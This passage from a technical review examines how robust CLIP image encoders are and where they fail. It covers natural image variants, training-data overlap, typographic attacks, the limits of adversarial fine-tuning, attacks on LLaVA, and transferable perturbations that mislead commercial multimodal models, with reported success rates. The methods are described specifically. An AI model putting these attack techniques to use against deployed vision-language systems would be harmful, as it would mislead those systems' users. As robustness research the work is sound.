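- clean accuracy from the same run, the score on each dataset behind an average, and the variation between runs if anything is random;
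- which baseline scores are new measurements, and which paper the others come from.

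## Failures that small-perturbation tests leave out

Papers on CLIP often use "robust" in a sense unrelated to attacks. In 2021, Radford and colleagues used it for accuracy on natural variants of ImageNet, such as new photographs, sketches and paintings of the same kinds of object. These images differ from ImageNet's photographs because people collected them differently, not because anyone altered them to fool a classifier. Unmodified CLIP does well on them, but its robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under attack, is zero.

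### New photographs, sketches and paintings

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers lose many points of accuracy on such variants. The CLIP paper claimed that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of this gap. It tested only one image encoder for robustness, so Wang, Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison for all six in their RoZ benchmark.

They use two measures. Relative robustness is simply the difference between two models' accuracies on the variant. Effective robustness compares a model with what its ImageNet accuracy would lead one to expect:

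$$\text{effective robustness}=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{variant}}-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}\big),$$

where β is a trend line through the results of many standard models. The table gives accuracies in per cent for two of the architectures.

| Test set | Content | ResNet50, standard | ResNet50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the original photographs | 76.13 | 59.85 | 84.20 | 66.94 |
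| ImageNetV2 | new photographs, collected by ImageNet's own procedure | 62.70 | 52.64 | 74.13 | 62.52 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 35.05 | 60.51 | 50.89 | 77.82 |
| ImageNet Sketch | sketches | 22.20 | 35.46 | 38.10 | 48.47 |
| ObjectNet | objects in unusual positions and settings | 35.77 | 39.82 | 51.12 | 53.45 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that classifiers find hard | 0.81 | 22.75 | 50.64 | 49.39 |
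| YouTube-BB | video frames | 50.10 | 56.69 | 64.76 | 64.07 |
| ImageNet-Vid | video frames | 60.14 | 64.92 | 81.79 | 80.26 |

CLIP's largest and most consistent advantage is on renditions and sketches. Wang, Jia and colleagues write that CLIP beats its standard counterparts on every variant except ImageNetV2. That is true of the ResNets, but CLIP's ViT-B/16 also scores slightly below its counterpart on ImageNet-A and on both sets of video frames. Its effective robustness on those three sets is still high, because it nearly matches a network that is 17 points more accurate on ImageNet.

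The standard ResNet50 scores 0.81% on ImageNet-A because the dataset was built only from photographs that ResNet-50 models had misclassified, as *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) explains. That score therefore should not count in CLIP's favour.

None of this involves an attacker, and the small-perturbation scores don't predict the results. All ten networks in RoZ score close to zero on ImageNet under BIM at 8/255, but their accuracies on ImageNet-R range from 35% to 79%.

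### Had CLIP seen the test images before?

CLIP's training images came from the internet and may have included some of the test images or close copies. Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, looked for such overlap. Wang, Jia and colleagues consider that analysis unsound because it assumes that the overlapping images are otherwise like the rest of the test set.

Wang, Jia and colleagues removed every image that resembled a training image from each test set, then measured CLIP's accuracy again. OpenAI has not released the full training set, so they used YFCC100M, a public collection that they treat as part of it. They counted two images as overlapping if the cosine similarity of their vectors from CLIP's ResNet50x16 encoder exceeded a threshold. After the removal, CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose images are artificially altered and therefore unlikely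 to be on the web. The researchers conclude that overlap could explain part of CLIP's robustness to natural variants. They also found identical or very similar copies of ImageNetV2 photographs through Google Images, which shows that the copies are online but not that CLIP was trained on them.

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion implies. First, images that resemble many others are probably typical and easy, so removing them could lower the accuracy even of a model that had never seen YFCC100M. Testing a standard ImageNet classifier on the same reduced set would show how large this effect is. Second, overlap may also have raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet itself. Effective robustness depends on how the two accuracies relate, so it would change little if overlap raised both.

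Third, overlap with ImageNetV2 cannot explain CLIP's lead on renditions and sketches, because every CLIP encoder with a standard counterpart scores below that counterpart on ImageNetV2. Broader familiarity with drawn images might explain the lead. CLIP's training data surely contained many captioned cartoons and drawings, while ImageNet contains mostly photographs. That would make CLIP's success on ImageNet-R less surprising, but it would not mean that CLIP had trained on the test images.

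### Noise, blur and bad weather

RoZ also includes images that software has degraded but that were not designed to fool any model. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths each. Stylized ImageNet replaces the texture of each photograph with that of a painting. ImageNet-P contains short image sequences in which a change grows gradually. A higher flip index on ImageNet-P means that the predicted label changes more often within a sequence.

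| Network | ImageNet-C accuracy, standard | ImageNet-C accuracy, CLIP | Stylized ImageNet accuracy, standard | Stylized ImageNet accuracy, CLIP | ImageNet-P flip index, standard | ImageNet-P flip index, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 39.17 | 26.67 | 20.24 | 12.71 | 57.90 | 113.69 |
| ResNet101 | 44.10 | 32.07 | 24.25 | 17.01 | 53.02 | 98.91 |
| ViT-B/32 | 50.79 | 40.31 | 30.58 | 17.19 | 35.26 | 74.53 |
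| ViT-B/16 | 60.12 | 43.87 | 36.36 | 25.76 | 33.15 | 64.85 |

CLIP does worse in every comparison. On ImageNet-C, CLIP's lower clean accuracy accounts for much of the difference. The standard ViT-B/32 keeps 65% of its clean accuracy and CLIP's version keeps 64%. The gap is wider for ViT-B/16 (71% against 64%) and the two ResNets (about six points each).

On the flip index, which measures how often a model's label changes, CLIP is about half as stable as the standard networks under small, harmless changes such as a slight shift or a little more brightness. This is harder to attribute to low accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong label every time.

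CLIP handles paintings well but stylised photographs badly. Wang, Jia and colleagues suspect this is because artificially altered images were missing from the training data. Many people post paintings and cartoons with captions, but far fewer post photographs with replaced textures. CLIP's poor accuracy on MNIST digits, which are also rare on the web, fits this explanation.

Robust accuracy at 8/255 would not have predicted these results either. The size of the smallest successful perturbation was a better predictor. In all four pairs, DeepFool needs a larger median change to fool the standard network on ImageNet, and the standard network is also more robust to corruptions. But four pairs is a small sample, and the standard network is also more accurate on clean ImageNet images in every pair.

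### Writing the wrong word on the picture

Some attacks need no computation. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes one, called a typographic attack. CLIP contains units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, so the word "dog" on a photograph of a cat can lead CLIP to classify the cat as a dog.

Wang, Jia and colleagues built two test sets from the idea. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they picked a wrong class at random and wrote its name at eight fixed positions on the image. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which are much smaller, they used four positions. The table gives accuracy and, in parentheses, the share of images that the model assigned to the class written on them, both in per cent.

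| Network | CIFAR-10 with text, standard | CIFAR-10 with text, CLIP | ImageNet with text, standard | ImageNet with text, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 13.90 (8.16) | 0.22 (99.40) | 68.66 (0.03) | 22.61 (40.42) |
| ResNet101 | 27.03 (6.49) | 1.61 (97.97) | 69.70 (0.03) | 25.25 (37.76) |
| ViT-B/32 | 65.12 (3.73) | 17.08 (77.47) | 75.03 (0.02) | 45.06 (13.07) |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.42 (2.10) | 9.51 (89.84) | 80.05 (0.02) | 45.59 (25.07) |
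| ResNet50x4 | – | 1.06 (98.75) | – | 27.14 (44.21) |
| ResNet50x16 | – | 2.07 (97.85) | – | 27.99 (50.22) |

Standard networks also lose accuracy, but this is because four words cover much of a picture 32 pixels wide. The standard ResNet50's accuracy drops to 13.90% on CIFAR-10, yet it chooses the written class for only 8.16% of the images, slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing. CLIP's ViT-B/16 chooses the written class for 89.84% and the right one for 9.51%, so almost all of its mistakes come from reading the words in the picture.

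On ImageNet, the encoders that accept finer detail seem easier to mislead with text. ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches, follows the text about twice as often as ViT-B/32, and the largest ResNet follows it most often. This may be because these encoders recognize written text better. Searching for better prompts again made little difference.

This attack requires the ability to put text in the picture and guess one of the classifier's class names, but not access to the weights or even to the model's answers. People notice the text immediately, but it doesn't change what they see in the picture. Small-perturbation scores again fail to predict the result. CLIP's ViT-B/16 and the standard ViT-B/16 do almost equally badly against BIM on ImageNet, but they differ by 34 points when the images have text on them.

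The attack also works on real objects. RTA-100 contains 1,000 photographs of objects in 100 categories, each object with a misleading printed or handwritten label attached. Such a label stays readable across changes in lighting, distance and camera. A perturbation of 4/255 exists only in an image file, and if an attacker printed it to use on a real object, those changes would alter the pixel values by far more than four levels.

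### An audit of encoders trained on attacked images

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues tested whether adversarial fine-tuning helps with problems of this kind. They audited 22 models, including ordinary CLIP, six robust CLIP encoders (four FARE and two TeCoA), SigLIP2 and BLIP2. SigLIP2 is a newer relative of CLIP trained with a different loss, and BLIP2 joins an image encoder to a language model. They tested classification on ImageNet images with text added by software, RTA-100, ImageNet-A, and generated pictures they call natural language-induced adversarial examples.

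They made the generated pictures with a genetic algorithm that works on sentences:

1. For each of ten animals, it starts with 20 descriptions, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".
2. The image generator Z-Image draws a picture for each description.
3. The algorithm favours descriptions whose pictures a target classifier gets wrong, as long as CLIP still finds the picture similar to the name of the right animal.
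4. It recombines and slightly mutates the best descriptions, for eight generations in all.

The resulting descriptions fooled the target classifier more than 84% of the time. An attacker needs a text-to-image generator and repeated access to a classifier's outputs. The attacker controls the picture as a whole but not its individual pixels.

CLIP classified 38.25% of the generated pictures correctly. Robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both lower than ordinary CLIP's scores. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues conclude that robust CLIP does worse than CLIP in most cases, and that adversarial fine-tuning can make these weaknesses worse. SigLIP2, which was not trained on attacked images, had the best results in nearly every test.

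Robust CLIP's lower scores may partly reflect a general loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning on attacked ImageNet images lowers clean accuracy on other datasets, and a model that is worse at recognising things in general will also do worse on hard photographs. Showing that the fine-tuning adds a vulnerability would require comparing each encoder's score with its accuracy on similar images without the difficulty, such as the same objects photographed without their labels.

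The audit left BLIP2 out of the classification test. When outlining objects, BLIP2 was fairly insensitive to added text but performed poorly overall. In question answering, the BLIP2 versions with the FLAN-T5 language model were more robust to misleading text and to generated pictures than those with OPT.

In the audit, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors inside CLIP. When a picture contains misleading text, certain attention heads (the units that determine which patches of an image influence each other) respond strongly to the letters, and switching off a single critical head can change accuracy by more than 15 points. They found no consistent pattern across heads for ImageNet-A and the generated pictures. Removing a few heads might therefore reduce errors caused by misleading text but probably wouldn't help with the others.

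### Why small-perturbation training need not help

Adversarial fine-tuning trains an encoder to give nearly the same vector to two images that differ by at most ε at every pixel. Adding black letters to a white background changes the pixels under them by the full brightness range, about 64 times a budget of 4/255. Even if no change of up to 4/255 to any possible image moved the vector by more than a distance *m*, adding the text could move it by as much as 64*m*, because the change divides into 64 steps of that size. Real training does not achieve this stability, because it enforces it only around the training images and not around the intermediate images with fainter text.

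FARE has a further problem with text in images, because it trains the encoder to keep the original CLIP's vectors for unattacked images. If the original places a photograph of a cat with the word "dog" on it near the caption for dogs, an encoder that matched those vectors exactly would place it there too. TeCoA trains on the correct labels, but few ImageNet photographs carry the name of another class, so the training rarely penalises this mistake.

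Both methods may also make encoders less sensitive to fine detail, which is what small perturbations alter. ImageNet-A contains many cluttered scenes in which fine detail could matter. The audit does not test this explanation, but results from larger systems give it some support.

### Captions and answers from LLaVA

Many systems that answer questions about images use CLIP to process the images. LLaVA, for example, passes the output of a CLIP image encoder through a small connecting layer to a language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of LLaVA with different encoders and attacked each complete system.

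The attacker has access to all the weights, can change every pixel within the perturbation budget, and runs 100 steps of APGD to make the correct caption or answer less likely. A stronger version tries several correct captions in turn, repeating the attack on the images where it has not yet succeeded. CIDEr, the caption score, measures how closely a caption matches those written by people and can exceed 100. Each score comes from 500 images. The last column shows accuracy without an attack on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs.

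| Encoder | COCO captions, clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | Stronger attack, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 | 42.86 |
| FARE | 108.69 | 67.22 | 48.55 | 17.91 | 31.00 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.80 | 60.68 | 38.06 | 14.96 | 24.86 |
| ViT-B/16, trained only on attacked ImageNet images | 77.31 | 53.46 | 29.34 | 11.34 | 9.80 |
| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | 106.33 | 92.06 | 70.91 | 43.90 | 20.96 |
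| AdvXL before its ImageNet stage, ViT-L/14 | 120.31 | 102.26 | 80.96 | 53.14 | 38.98 |
| AdvXL before its ImageNet stage, ViT-H/14 | 122.66 | 109.73 | 87.79 | 57.23 | 42.26 |

With plain CLIP as its image encoder, LLaVA keeps about a tenth of its caption score under adversarial perturbations of 4/255. It keeps 57% with Sim-CLIP, a fine-tuned encoder similar to FARE, and 89% with the best AdvXL encoder. The smaller AdvXL encoder has the same ViT-L/14 architecture as CLIP and still keeps 85%, so size does not explain the difference.

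Robustness to small perturbations therefore carries over from the encoder to the system when the attack is of the same kind. Malik and colleagues also propose a way to predict this before building the system. They fit a linear map from a robust encoder's output to CLIP's vectors, use the result as a zero-shot classifier, and measure its accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255. The AdvXL encoders did well in this test and those trained only on ImageNet did badly. The same difference later appeared in LLaVA, but only three of the robust encoders tested this way were also tried there (two from AdvXL and the ViT-B/16), so the results show that the test can separate two groups but not that it can rank many models.

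ImageNet accuracy alone would have been a worse guide to performance in LLaVA. AdvXL's high ImageNet scores come from models whose last training stage used attacked ImageNet images with their labels. LLaVA produces better captions with the ViT-H/14 from before that stage than with the one from after it, whether or not the images are attacked. The last column shows a possible cause. The ImageNet stage lowers accuracy on questions about text from 42.26% to 20.96%, and fine-tuning CLIP into FARE or Sim-CLIP also lowers it by 12 to 18 points. Encoders trained on attacked ImageNet images thus lose some of the fine detail needed for reading. The audit suggests that they can still read a large misleading label.

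Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the rest of LLaVA. With plain CLIP as the encoder, the average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the stronger attack was zero. With the robust ViT-L/14, the training raised the average caption score under that attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%. It seems that most of the system's robustness has to come from the encoder, but retraining the encoder at this stage lowered the caption score under attack to 35.1, compared with 43.5 without retraining it.

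Adding random noise to each image before LLaVA processes it was surprisingly effective with plain CLIP, even against an attack that averaged its gradients over many noisy copies. Malik and colleagues warn that the gain does not extend to attackers who know everything about the defence. They also found that noise moves the vectors of attacked images more than those of clean ones, the opposite of the observation behind TTC. One attack targets LLaVA's answers and the other CLIP's labels, but anyone using a defence that relies on either pattern needs to know which kind of attack to expect.

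### One perturbation for many encoders

The attacks on LLaVA need its weights, which are public. Companies keep the weights of their commercial models secret, so an attacker has to transfer attacks from another model or query the target. The transfer attacks in RoZ looked weak, but they used a ResNet-152 as the stand-in for CLIP.

A better choice of stand-ins changes the picture. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a single perturbation that works on any image and any CLIP encoder. It minimises the average similarity between the vectors of the altered and original images,

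$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 12/255}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big),$$

where the *f*<sub>i</sub> are *k* encoders drawn from a pool of up to 64. At each step, the method picks the encoders that the current perturbation fools least, with a bonus for those it has rarely used.

The perturbation was tested on nine encoders outside the pool. With a pool of 64, its success rate, meaning the share of the clean score that a model loses, was 87.6% on CIFAR-10 and 63.4% on ImageNet. A model with 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be left with about 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbation also lowered caption scores on COCO by 29.6% for LLaVA and 64.1% for BLIP2.

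The size of the encoder pool affects the attack's success more than the method of selecting encoders from it. Average success over eight classification datasets rose from 48.4% with one encoder to 69.2% with 16 and 75.6% with 64. With the pool of 16, picking encoders at random gave 66.9%, 2.3 points less than the full method. The attacker doesn't need to know the target model's weights or see the image in advance, but must change the image's pixels before the model receives them. Huang and colleagues also report that adversarially trained encoders do not withstand the ℓ2 and patch versions of the attack, another sign that protection against one kind of change does not extend to others.

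All these victims are public models that Huang and colleagues held back from the attacker, so the experiment only imitates secrecy.

### Attacks on commercial models

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (August 2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues attacked five recent commercial models. Their attack, IAU-FOA, alters a source image so that five public models, three of them CLIP encoders, produce vectors for it that resemble those of an unrelated target image. It matches both the vector of the whole image and groups of patches, and varies brightness and colour during the search so that the perturbation depends less on any one encoder. The perturbation budget is 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget.

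The commercial model then describes the altered image, in at most 25 words, and the target image. GPT-4o rates how similar the two descriptions are, and a rating of at least 0.5 counts as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent over 1,000 image pairs, with two earlier attacks for comparison.

| Model under attack | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
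| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

Every column covers the same models, so the earlier attacks' low scores on the GPT models overstated those models' robustness. The results in the last column may overstate it too. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 77.1% on ten commercial models with only three CLIP encoders as stand-ins. The attack uses the last several layers of each encoder instead of only the final output. The paper also reports that letting a model reason for longer gave no reliable protection and sometimes strengthened the attack's effect.

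Processing the image first helps somewhat. On a sample of 100 pairs and six slightly older commercial models, JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, a median filter lowered it to 60.5%, and DISCO, a learned image-cleaning method, lowered it to 58.7%. The sample was easier to attack than the full set of 1,000 pairs, on which all three attacks scored about 10 points lower. Jia, Qin and colleagues did not design IAU-FOA to get past these defenses.

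Success rates of this kind depend heavily on the judge's threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) requires a rating of 0.8, and its own attack succeeds on 54.3% of images with GPT-4o and 17.7% with GPT-5.4. The older M-Attack reaches 2.1% on GPT-5.4 at this threshold, but 21.9% in the tests by Jia, Qin and colleagues, who require only 0.5. The lower threshold may count descriptions that name the target's main subject but miss everything else about it, though the two tests also differ in other ways, such as the choice of stand-in models.

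The attacks work best on encoders that resemble CLIP. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks on shopping agents, reports rough success rates of 82% on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, but calls these figures preliminary. Making the images on two public stand-in models also raised the success rate against GPT-4o, from 13% or 16% with either model alone to 41% with both.

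These success rates measure something different from robust accuracy, because the models write descriptions instead of choosing from a list of classes, and the attacker has to evoke one particular target, which is harder than causing any mistake. An attacker needs only public encoders and control over the pixels of the uploaded file. Outsiders cannot run a white-box test on a model with secret weights, so they have no small-perturbation score to compare with these results. CLIP's score of zero at far smaller perturbation budgets showed how easily an attacker can steer public encoders, but not how much of that control would transfer to someone else's model.
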